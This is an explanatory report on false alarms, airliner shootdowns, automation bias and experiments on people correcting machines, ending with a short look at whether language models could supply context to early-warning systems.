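The record contains no real attacks, so an officer who always said "false alarm" without looking at the screen would have a perfect score. A careful officer would be slightly less likely to achieve that score. If a careful officer wrongly believed 2% of serious false alarms, the chance of rejecting ten in a row would be 0.98^10, or 82%, compared with 100% for the officer who always said "false alarm".

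The record described so far contains about ten serious missile alarms. If each was an independent test, even people who wrongly believed 26% of false alarms would have about a 5% chance of getting through all ten without a mistake (0.74^10 is about 0.05). The clean record is therefore encouraging, but it can't rule out a fairly high rate of error. It is also subject to a selection effect, because if a false alarm had led to nuclear war, there might be few people left to compile a record.

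Missile tests at least show how well the sensors detect real launches. Wainstein and colleagues report that an American radar network, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere, detected 198 of 210 Soviet intercontinental missile tests in 1966 and 1967, or 94%. No such figure exists for how often officers would recognise an attack and report it in time.

Secrecy makes the number of false alarms uncertain. The National Security Archive says that the brief alarm of 28 May 1980 was publicly unknown until the Archive published Brown's memo in 2012, and that it is still unknown whether there were significant incidents in the years after the Cuban crisis. It later published *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*, more than four decades after some of the events. Governments have reason to hide alarms that people handled badly, but they also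 have little reason to publicise those that an officer quickly dismissed, so it's hard to say whether the missing cases would make operators' record look better or worse.

The bias from retelling is easier to predict. Writers prefer stories about a person who defies a machine to stories about a technician who adjusts a receiver. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, part of the collection "Heroes and Hiccups", credits Petrov with a "gut feeling" and leaves out his doubts about the equipment and the number of missiles. Slemon's question about Khrushchev has similarly survived because it takes one line to tell and needs no explanation of radar. If an officer had believed a false alarm for three minutes, until a colleague telephoned, the story would be much less appealing, and the officer might never have told it to anyone.

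## When has context led operators to the wrong answer?

Air defence crews make much the same judgement about aircraft as missile warning officers make about missiles, but their record is worse. Soviet crews in 1983, American crews in 1988 and Iranian crews in 2020 each shot down an airliner when they were expecting an enemy, killing 735 people in total. In the first two cases, radar had tracked the aircraft correctly.

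### Korean Air Lines 007

On 1 September 1983, a Korean Boeing 747 flying from Alaska to Seoul strayed into Soviet airspace over the Kamchatka peninsula and then the island of Sakhalin. A Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, published its second investigation in 1993, after Russia handed over the flight recorders. It concluded that the crew had left the autopilot holding a constant compass heading and had not noticed the plane drifting off course.

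Soviet radar correctly showed a large aircraft that had crossed Kamchatka and did not answer a military identification signal. But a foreign airliner couldn't have answered that signal either, so the lack of a reply didn't distinguish an airliner from a spy plane. An American RC-135 reconnaissance plane had been flying off Kamchatka that night, and the investigators found that Soviet commanders assumed the intruder was an RC-135. In the recorded conversations, one general wondered whether the intruder might be civilian, but another, Anatoly Kornukov, dismissed the idea because the plane had flown over Kamchatka.

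The fighter pilot, Gennady Osipovich, told ground controllers that the aircraft's navigation lights were on and a strobe was flashing, which would be odd for a spy plane. In 1996 he told the New York Times that he had also seen two rows of windows and recognised a civilian type. But he reasoned that a civilian plane is easy to convert for military use, so nothing he could see from his cockpit would have counted against the theory that it was a spy plane.

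The Soviet Union had tracked the airliner for about two hours, far longer than operators have to assess any missile alarm. But the plane was about to leave Soviet airspace, and the investigators found that commanders hurried and did not make exhaustive efforts to identify it.

### The climb of Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used for both civilian and military flights. Seven minutes later, the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compares the crew's testimony with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system.

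The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Intelligence reports had warned of one over the 4 July weekend, Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, and Iranian fighters had flown during a sea battle in April. The year before, an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, killing 37 sailors. Standing orders also labelled every aircraft coming from Iran "unknown assumed enemy" before anybody had examined it.

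An operator then saw an identification code that Iranian F-14s used, although the Airbus sent a civilian code throughout its flight. Fogarty's team concluded that he had probably selected the Airbus on his screen as it took off, but left his equipment listening for replies from the distance of the airport for almost 90 seconds. Unusual atmospheric conditions were carrying signals a long way, so the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and a colleague put that more specific label on the ship's large displays.

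From then on, several of the crew remembered an aircraft that behaved quite differently from the one on the tapes.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the tapes (feet) | What a crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 feet, then descending |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 feet |
| 12 | 12,370 | Hearing that it had dropped 5,000 to 6,000 feet |
| 10 (missile launch) | 12,950 | 7,800 feet |
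| 8 (missile impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 feet |

The airliner climbed until the missiles hit it. Some of the crew's memories of a descent may come from after the impact, because Fogarty's team noticed that the airliner fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds later. But this can't explain all of them, because the captain, Will Rogers, testified that he had heard reports of a descent before he decided to fire. The investigators put the first report 20 to 30 seconds before his decision.

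Most of these reports came from one petty officer, whose own console would have shown a steady climb. Navy medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which someone convinced that an attack is under way unconsciously distorts the data to fit. Fogarty's team also considered the simpler possibility that the petty officer read out only the distance, which was falling, and his colleagues took it for altitude, or that he confused the two numbers himself. Even then, the crew's expectations would help explain why nobody questioned him. The officer advising Rogers had the correct altitude on his console but did not look at it.

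The senior officers who reviewed the case disagreed about how much the mistake mattered. General George Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, since an aircraft nine miles away at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. Crowe is right that climbing didn't rule out an attack, but a descent towards the ship would have looked much more like one. The combat system's data was more accurate than the crew's reports, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on that data alone.

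Some of the context that misled the crew was true but incomplete. An operator checked the airline schedule, but the flight didn't match it because it was 27 minutes late. Rogers found the aircraft's position suspicious because it was three or four miles from the centre of its air corridor, and the airliners he had seen kept to the middle. The corridor was 20 miles wide, but a display showed it as a single line.

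The crew's experience of other aircraft was also a skewed sample, because ships mostly radio challenges to aircraft that already look suspicious. In the month before the shooting, American ships in the area had issued 150 of these challenges. Of those, 125 were to Iranian military aircraft and only two were to airliners, so a sailor who judged by them would expect a fighter. For departures from Bandar Abbas, the investigation lists one F-14 patrol a day for the previous eight days and ten civilian flights scheduled for that Sunday. The airport had other military aircraft and the gun battle made a fighter more likely, so the odds of an airliner were lower than ten to one. Still, an airliner was much more likely than the crew's recent experience suggested.

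### The same data eighteen miles away

USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles from the Vincennes, received almost the same information over a data link. Its captain, David Carlson, decided the aircraft was no threat. In a case study published by the US Naval Institute, he explains that it was slow and climbing, gave off no radar signals, and was well within range of American missiles. He also knew of no precedent for an F-14 attacking a ship.

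Carlson also believed the F-14 label, at least at first. He reached a different conclusion because he had more detailed expectations of how an F-14 would attack and compared them with what the aircraft was doing. His position was also easier because nobody was firing at his ship and the aircraft wasn't flying towards it. His later recollections might be less reliable because he became a harsh critic of Rogers, but he gave investigators much the same assessment in 1988.

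He didn't pass it on to the Vincennes. When he heard that Rogers intended to shoot, he went through his reasoning again and wondered what he had missed. The Vincennes had better equipment and an intelligence team, so he thought, "He must know something I don't know." Specialists on his own ship were identifying the aircraft's code as civilian, but they told him too late.

The case study also criticises the official investigation for omissions. The unclassified report did not mention that the Vincennes had entered Iranian waters, and data made public in 1992 showed that the gunboats turned towards the cruiser only after Rogers had permission to fire. If so, Rogers had helped create the emergency in which he had to judge the aircraft.

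The false report of a descent also reached the Pentagon. Crowe first told the public the plane was diving at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

### Flight 752

In the early hours of 8 January 2020, Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, in retaliation for the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Its air defences then waited for an American response. Tehran's airport stayed open, and a few hours later an Iranian missile crew shot down a Ukraine International Airlines Boeing 737 just after take-off, killing 176 people.

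This time an instrument was wrong. Iran's civil aviation authority reported in 2021 that soldiers had moved the missile unit and failed to realign it with north, so the bearings it showed were off by 105 degrees. An airliner leaving Tehran therefore seemed to be approaching the city from the southwest. The operator took it for a hostile target, which a Revolutionary Guard commander said was a cruise missile in the operator's mind. He tried to report it to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders were not to fire without approval, but he fired less than a minute after noticing the aircraft, and again about 30 seconds later.

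The alignment error alone should not have been enough to make the operator mistake the aircraft for a cruise missile. Cruise missiles usually fly low, and this aircraft was climbing steadily from the direction of take-off, although the operator did not know which direction that was. On a quiet morning, he would probably have guessed that an unexplained target near an international airport was an airliner.

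Nearly all of this information comes from Iran, which denied for three days that a missile was involved. A Canadian government team that reviewed the evidence in 2021 found no sign that the shooting was premeditated, but criticised Iran for offering little proof of its account and for leaving the airspace open.

### Too little context, and a human false alarm

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The crews had accepted wrong classifications from their computers, which identified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

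The British board of inquiry found that the criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types in use worldwide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery had limited contact with other units because its communications equipment had not yet arrived, and the crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had concentrated on generic threats, with little on the weapons Iraq had or on spotting false alarms.

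These crews needed more context. Someone who knew that Iraq was unlikely to fire an anti-radiation missile, and that the sky was full of allied aircraft, would have had good grounds to doubt the computer. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that its operators had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot batteries, so even a very rare error was likely eventually. Automation bias plausibly explains the crews' behaviour, although it is easier to isolate in an experiment than in a wartime accident.

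On 13 January 2018, an officer at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false warning to phones across the islands that a ballistic missile was on its way. The Federal Communications Commission found that a supervisor had started an unannounced drill at a shift change, using a recorded message that included both "exercise" and "this is not a drill". The officer said he had believed the attack was real, although others on the shift understood that it was a drill.

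North Korea had tested long-range missiles the previous year, and Hawaii had begun practising for an attack, so the message was easier to believe than it would have been a few years earlier. No sensor had detected a missile, and the US military confirmed within about three minutes that there was none, but the agency had no correction ready and took 38 minutes to send one to the public.

### RYAN, a computer that scored the danger of war

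Because operators can misjudge the political situation, a government might hope that a computer would assess it more objectively. The Soviet Union tried this in 1979, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, when it created a program that estimated the risk of an American surprise attack from a wide range of military, political and economic indicators. The program was called RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a sudden nuclear missile attack.

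The designers set American power at 100. They believed that the Soviet Union was safe as long as its score was at least 60. The program calculated that Soviet power was falling relative to American power and would reach 45 by 1984.

Even if every input was accurate, the score measured only relative strength. A 45 meant danger only to someone who already believed that the United States would attack the Soviet Union once it was far enough ahead. The program's designers did believe this, but its calculations could not test that belief, so the score was not independent confirmation of their fear. There was also some historical evidence against the belief, since the United States had not attacked the Soviet Union while it was the only nuclear power, from 1945 to 1949.

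In May 1981, the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a joint effort, also called RYAN, to look for signs of an attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, later described instructions to watch for signs such as lights on late in government buildings. Officials work late for many reasons, so this sign is nearly as likely in peacetime as before a war. Gordievsky also said that officers sent home alarming reports they didn't believe because Moscow had asked for them. Adding such reports to a model could make its conclusion look better supported without making it more likely to be true.

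Some of the signs were real, though. American bombers flew towards Soviet airspace and turned away just before entering it, and in 1981 a fleet of 83 American and allied ships sailed undetected into the Norwegian Sea. These operations were partly meant to unsettle Soviet commanders. A system that registered more threatening behaviour was therefore accurate, even if the intention inferred from that behaviour was wrong.

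The fear supposedly peaked in November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In 1990, a board that reviews intelligence for the US president concluded that Soviet military leaders "may have been seriously concerned" that the exercise was cover for a real attack. According to evidence from the board's report, listed by the National Security Archive (2016), the Warsaw Pact flew more than 36 intelligence flights, moved nuclear weapons to the units that would use them, and grounded nearly all its other aircraft for a week, probably to have them ready for combat.

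There are good reasons for doubt. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* reports that the board had no access to Soviet archives and did not interview Soviet officials. The board relied mainly on a defector, other human sources and intercepted signals. The American analysts who decided in 1984 that the Soviet Union was bluffing reportedly still held that view. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, who later headed the Soviet General Staff, said in 1990 that he didn't remember Able Archer and had felt no "immediate threat of war", though he had thought at the time that the United States might eventually start one. The historian Simon Miles, who studied the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries, argued in 2020 that their observers had watched the exercise calmly and that RYAN was far from operational then.

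The National Interest also considers it unclear how much Soviet leaders believed the computer's results. If Miles is right, the leaders can hardly have relied on those results in November 1983. They were afraid before the program existed, and no public evidence links the score of 45 to any military decision. RYAN's design would have reinforced a mistaken fear in anyone who trusted it, but there's little evidence that this happened in 1983.

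### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

A more recent machine also combined information from many sources and produced a false report of a threat. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, an American intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. CNN's account of what followed, which nuclear-news reprinted as *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), relies on four anonymous sources. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said military planes were in the air.

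An analyst in a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, a format military officials trust. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who said that bad analysts have always left out the uncertainty in their sources, but that AI makes it "so much easier to be confident in the assessment".

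Just before the operation, officials "dug deeper" into the report, found that the analyst had used AI, and discovered the mistake. CNN did not report who these officials were, what made them look again or how they established that the cargo was something else. It could not learn what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. According to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately comment. Three senators asked for an investigation, but IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material they released did not independently establish what had happened.

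This makes the case weak evidence for or against human judgement. Keating considers it an apparent textbook example of automation bias, but that is hard to tell without knowing what else the analyst had seen. The officials might have noticed something implausible or followed a routine check before a dangerous operation. One of CNN's sources, who said the report "almost started a war", was assuming that China would have responded to a boarding with force.

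### Expected enemies and missing checks

The crews who shot down the airliners expected an enemy and believed they had to act soon, but so did some of the officers who correctly dismissed missile alarms.

| Case | Enemy expected | Time available | Separate check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean Air Lines 007 | Yes | About two hours, rushed at the end | Pilot's view of the lights, which commanders disregarded |
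| Iran Air 655 | Yes | Under four minutes for the captain | None, although the altitude was on a nearby console |
| Flight 752 | Yes | Under a minute | None, because the message failed |
| Tampa alarm, October 1962 | Yes | A few minutes | No explosion at the predicted time |
| Simulated attack, November 1979 | Less than in a crisis | A few minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| Chinese ship, 2026 | Probably | Apparently hours or more | Officials re-examined the report |

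The cases differ most clearly in whether somebody compared the alarm with separate evidence and accepted the result. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, officers had more reason to expect an attack than Rogers did, but they could wait to see whether the predicted explosion happened. Time seems to matter mainly because it allows for such a check. The Soviet commanders of 1983 had plenty of time but used little of it to identify what they were following.

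Six cases can't prove this, especially since the shootings are famous because they went wrong. Expecting an enemy usually doesn't lead to a disaster. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships challenged Iranian military aircraft 125 times in the same tense conditions and shot none of them down.

The consequences of waiting were also different. Rogers believed that an F-14 might sink his ship if he held his fire, and that firing would at worst destroy one aircraft. An officer facing a nuclear alarm has much more reason for caution, as Petrov's case suggested.

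A second person is also less useful as a check if both people start from the same assumption. On the Vincennes, the petty officer's reports and the F-14 label made each other seem more credible. Rogers heard several people describe an attack, but most of their reports depended on a single stray signal from the airport. Carlson had reached his own conclusion from the radar data but discounted it because he assumed Rogers knew more.

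## What do experiments show about people correcting machines?

In an accident like the Vincennes shooting, so many things go wrong together that it's hard to say which mattered. An experimenter can change one thing at a time, such as how often an alarm is false, and usually knows the right answer in every case. But experiments are less realistic, because most participants in the laboratory studies were students or members of the public who lost a few points at most for a mistake.

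### False alarms in a simulated chemical plant

People who hear too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms altogether, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) studied this effect in four laboratory experiments with 256 students, reported in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*.

Each student ran a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute passed a quality monitor, which showed a green or a red light for each. The student could let the container through or send it back, while also doing mental arithmetic to order chemicals. The monitor caught 80% of the bad containers and gave a false alarm for 40% of the good ones, so a red light had a likelihood ratio of only 2. (The hypothetical missile alarm in the earlier worked example had a ratio of 9,900.)

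The monitor was the same for every group, but the share of bad containers differed. Only 10% of the red lights were correct when about 1 container in 19 was bad, and 90% were correct when 9 in 11 were bad. In other groups, 30%, 50% or 70% were correct. The students practised first, and then the experimenters gave them the exact figures.

In the first experiment, 56 students could not check whether a red light was a correct alarm. Those whose alarms were usually correct obeyed nearly all of them. Of the 35 students whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 3 obeyed nearly all, and the other 16 obeyed some and ignored the rest.

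Obeying only some alarms doesn't help if the person can't tell which ones are real. Suppose 30% of alarms are correct and someone obeys 30% of them at random. That person will be right 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7), while someone who ignores every alarm will be right 70% of the time. Ignoring them all earned the most points because the experimenters set the same penalty for obeying a false alarm as for ignoring a real one, but in missile warning it would mean dismissing every real attack.

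Another 80 students could check a container by opening an image that always showed its true condition. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they couldn't order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, students checked most of them, and nobody ignored nearly all of them.

The students with the worst alarms then made the best decisions about them, responding correctly to 98%, compared with 87% in the group whose alarms were nearly always correct. Students who trusted their alarms often skipped the check. But checking reduced the amount of other work students completed. Those whose alarms were correct half the time or less completed about 61 chemical orders per session, compared with 75 when there was nothing to check.

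Making each check take 14 seconds instead of 8 reduced checking only slightly. Giving students a third task had a larger effect. Three of the 12 students with the least reliable alarms now ignored more than 90% of them, and students whose alarms were correct 70% of the time mostly obeyed without checking. People who can check an alarm may therefore stop doing so when they are busy, as command post staff would be during a crisis.

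Like the students in these experiments, the officers in the American false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could compare the alarm with the underlying data. But the students' image always showed whether the alarm was right, whereas a radar that shows no missiles may be broken, or the missiles may still be out of range. The students also saw several red lights a minute and had nobody to consult.

Manzey and colleagues suggest that if nobody can check an alarm and it is correct more than half the time, designers might as well automate the response, since people will obey it anyway. This advice would be terrible for a nuclear launch, because automating the response to an alarm that was correct 70% of the time would start a war by mistake in three out of ten alarms.

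Where missing a real event is much worse than a false alarm, they recommend requiring operators to respond to every alert, as airline pilots do with collision warnings. Strategic Air Command's old rule of readying the bombers at any sign of attack followed the same logic, and it was tolerable because the crews could switch their engines off again.

They also favour alarms that come with a rating of how likely the alarm is to be correct. Such alarms have improved decisions in other experiments where people had no separate data. The rating only helps if it is accurate, and Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the highest rating.

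### Wrong advice about an aircraft

Students in the plant had to decide whether to believe an alarm, whereas people in experiments on automation bias often form an opinion before seeing a different one from the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a task of this kind to 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave it to 236 US Army cadets at West Point.

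Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail of each of ten aircraft whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After most answers, a supposed AI system or human analyst recommended an identification, and the participant could keep the original answer or change it. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

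Across the nine countries, people with more background in AI (knowledge, familiarity and experience) relied on it more, up to a point where reliance levelled off. People with the least background were slightly inclined to reject the AI's advice, and people with a little background were the most likely to trust it too much. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know.

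The pattern is plausible, but the experiment probably provides little evidence about real experts. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both questions about how AI works. General knowledge of AI is also different from knowledge of a specific system, such as knowing that a particular radar has just come back from repair.

The cadets did better than 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were of similar age and had also attended university. After adjusting for differences such as sex and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed the AI's advice in 8% of cases when it was wrong, compared with 18% for the public. The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing, while the public barely distinguished between the two. So the cadets seem to have used a simple form of system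 knowledge.

Military training may explain the difference, but the comparison can't establish that because the groups also differed in other ways. In practice rounds, the public chose correctly 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while the cadets managed 77%. The public therefore had more reason to take advice. They also took part in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, while the cadets took part in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this three-year gap doesn't matter much, but they accept that it probably explains some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI.

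They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed wrong advice. This figure is probably misleading. The analysis was supposed to cover only advice that contradicted a participant's first answer, but it includes 516 trials by cadets, close to the 524 we would expect if it covered every easy round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). About half of that advice was correct, so the 229 rejections counted would mean that cadets turned down nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice. More likely, most of them had already given the right answer and kept it.

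A missile warning officer is in a harder position than these participants, who gave an answer before they saw the advice. Forming an answer first probably makes it easier to resist wrong advice, and Petrov saw "launch" on his screen before he had formed any view.

A very reliable machine can also make people worse at correcting it. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of automation bias with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. The students in the chemical plant similarly stopped checking their best alarms. Operators of an early-warning system that went years without a serious false alarm might therefore be less ready for the next one.

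### When human discretion helps and when it does harm

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. These losses tended to occur in tasks that involved making decisions, while tasks that involved creating something had better results.

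The result also depended on whether people or the AI were more accurate on their own. The combination tended to beat both when people were more accurate, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was more accurate. AI has improved a great deal since those experiments, so it is probably now more accurate than people at more tasks.

Missile warning is hard to classify in this way because the computer and the officer have different tasks. The computer may well be better at recognising a rocket plume, while the officer may well be better at judging whether an attack is under way.

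In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail decisions in which judges could overrule an algorithm. When they did so, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% were more accurate than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less strongly to dramatic recent events.

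All the judges could use facts from outside the algorithm, but only a few improved on it. This fits earlier evidence from Meehl and others that extra information often doesn't help. Much political context also consists of dramatic recent events, and an officer who reads about a shot-down airliner in the morning may give it too much weight that night.

Discretion can also cause harm that accuracy doesn't measure. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of a Kentucky bail reform that gave judges a recommended default based on risk scores. Judges imposed harsher conditions than the default more often on Black defendants than on comparable white ones. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by contrast, the judgement of staff who screened child welfare calls reduced the gap between Black and white children in how often a call led to an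 investigation, from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%.

A related study of child welfare hotlines examined a situation closer to a false alarm. Staff were less likely to follow a risk score when the displayed score was wrong, even though overruling it required a supervisor's approval. They could do this because they had the details of the call as well as the score. But Lee and colleagues also cite an experiment in which human monitors were less likely to step in when a recommendation was at its least accurate. Having a person in charge is not enough if that person has no good way to recognise bad recommendations.

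Alur and colleagues found that, on the chest X-rays described earlier, human judgement added a lot of predictive value in cases where several algorithms agreed. Machines can agree because they share a blind spot, as with the many checks that Petrov's alarm passed.

### What the college advisers knew

A field study at Georgia State University offers some of the best evidence that people use context a machine lacks. Advisers there used software that flagged students at risk of failing. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) examined records of 5,269 meetings that five advisers held with students. After each meeting, the adviser recorded which of 20 interventions they had used, such as correcting a student's schedule or sending them to see an instructor.

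The researchers adapted the test that Alur, Laine and colleagues had used on emergency-room decisions. In their version, an intervention passed if students who looked alike in the university's records had different results depending on whether they received it.

Five types of intervention passed the test. From this, Schechtman and colleagues estimate that two out of three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted". The advisers' notes support this, since they mention money troubles, career plans and personal circumstances that no algorithm could have found in the records.

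The word "plausibly" matters because an intervention can pass the test without any expertise. Suppose advisers assigned tutoring at random and it raised the grades of everyone who received it. Tutored students would then do better than similar students who weren't tutored, so tutoring would pass. An intervention that did nothing would also pass if advisers gave it mainly to students they sensed were struggling. In that case the advisers would know something useful but achieve nothing with it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that it is impossible to tell from records of this kind which explanation is right.

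A randomised trial of the whole programme gives firmer evidence that some part of it worked. Students in the programme had a graduation rate 7% higher after six years than those with ordinary advisers. But they also received regular reviews of their degree plans and more intensive advising, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of the advisers' discretion. Georgia State was also the only one of the eleven participating institutions with significant benefits.

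The advisers could also ask questions, which is probably the most useful parallel with missile warning. They could find out about an unpaid bill or a sick parent rather than rely on a general impression of the student. The American officers who telephoned NORAD in June 1980 did something similar, though they had only minutes to do it, while the advisers had a semester.

Admissions officers also had plenty of other information, which seems to have made them hard to sway. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective American university. They built two models that predicted admission equally well but placed more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each application, they randomly chose which model's score the officers would see. A more favourable score made almost no difference to an applicant's chance of admission.

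So a bad score would have done little damage, though perhaps a good one wouldn't have helped much either. The experiment can't show whether the officers were right to pay so little attention to it, because there is no correct answer about whom to admit.

### The Nuclear Biscuit

None of these people had to decide whether to start a nuclear war. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt came closest to testing that decision with a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, named after the card of codes that an American president carries. The participant plays the president, learns that missiles are on their way, and has less than 15 minutes to choose a response. Weiner and Kütt collected their data in late 2021 from Princeton students and policy professionals in Washington, according to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security.

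Two-thirds of participants chose to launch nuclear weapons even when they had heard that the alarm might be false, according to Riles in *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, a podcast interview with Weiner. While the study was still under way, Kütt told the Guardian that most people had chosen to escalate the conflict and very few had not responded at all, which suggests an even higher share.

Weiner and Kütt describe the work as one experiment and two controlled observations. In a Princeton SGS seminar abstract, they conclude that the results cast doubt on whether any president would decide as rationally as American policy assumes.

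The participants had a different task from a duty officer's and no sensor displays to compare, so the result isn't good evidence that people can't recognise a false alarm. Someone who launched might have been convinced that the attack was real, or might have been unsure and worried about losing the American missiles. Weiner and Kütt, who wrote *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), have deposited transcripts of the sessions and later interviews, which might help to separate these motives. To find out how much the warning about false alarms mattered, we would need the launch rate among similar people who didn't hear it.

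The choices offered may also have raised the number of launches. In *’15 minutes to save the world’*, Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation for the Guardian. He had three options on paper, and the mildest would have killed at least five million people. Weiner later tested the effect of such a list in a separate survey experiment. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* (2025) reports that more people declined to launch when the list included not launching as an option. Some of those who would otherwise have picked the attack with the fewest deaths apparently did not want to attack at all.

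This improvement is cheap and doesn't require better sensors. A president who doubts the alarm may still launch if every document on the desk describes an attack.

The study is limited because its participants were students and policy professionals, not presidents, and they wore headsets and knew that nobody would die. Global Zero, a group that campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, also helped to fund and design the simulation. Its involvement is a reason to want people with other views to repeat the study, though it doesn't make the result wrong.

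### Rare events, extreme stakes and trained crews

People corrected machines best when they had separate information about the case and enough time to look at it. The students could open an image of the container, and the hotline staff knew what the caller had said. Training probably helps too, but the evidence from the cadets is weak. Separate information was much less reliable when people had to decide what it implied, as most of the judges did.

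How far this applies to missile warning is uncertain, because each study leaves out something important.

| Study | Trained for the task? | Separate information? | How often did they decide? | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues | Briefly | Yes, in three of four experiments | Several times a minute | A few euros |
| Kahn and colleagues | Briefly | Yes, in the easier rounds | Ten times in one session | Imaginary |
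| Schechtman and colleagues | Yes | Yes, from talking to students | Thousands of meetings | A student's degree |
| Lee and colleagues | Yes | Yes, the full application | Thousands of applications | A place at university |
| Weiner and Kütt | No | No sensor data to compare | One simulated crisis | Imaginary nuclear war |

Researchers can't easily fill the gap, partly because rare events require so many trials. To be reasonably confident that crews would dismiss fewer than 1% of real attacks, a researcher would need about 300 simulated attacks without a mistake (0.99^300 is about 0.05). If attacks were kept rare, at 1 alarm in 100, the crews would have to judge 30,000 alarms. At three possible threats a week, the most that American officers typically handled in 1979, this would take more than 190 years. Many crews could share the work in simulators, but a realistic test would need even more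 alarms, because a real officer should expect far fewer than 1 in 100 to be an attack.

Armed forces already run exercises in which trained crews respond to simulated attacks. But the crews usually know it's an exercise, so they aren't afraid and have little reason to doubt what they see. An experimenter could hide this from them, but that could cause a false alarm. Hawaii's false missile warning in 2018 began when one officer mistook an unannounced drill for a real attack.

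## Can AI supply the context that older warning systems lacked?

The warning computers of 1979 to 1983 applied fixed rules to sensor data. Nobody could have given Petrov's computer news reports or told NORAD's in plain English that engineers were testing software that morning. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process both kinds of information, as well as intelligence reports, maintenance logs, launch notices and military doctrine, so a machine no longer has to judge an alarm from its sensors alone.

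RYAN, the Soviet program that scored the danger of war, used political information, but people first had to turn it into a list of indicators. Language models can use such information without that step. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes agents, language models that plan their own steps and operate other software. An agent could compare a drone's video of four vehicles with a patrol's report of a small convoy and an intercepted request for fuel, and treat any mismatch as a clue. Davidovic is writing about battlefields, and she accepts that it's unclear how far armed forces have got with such agents.

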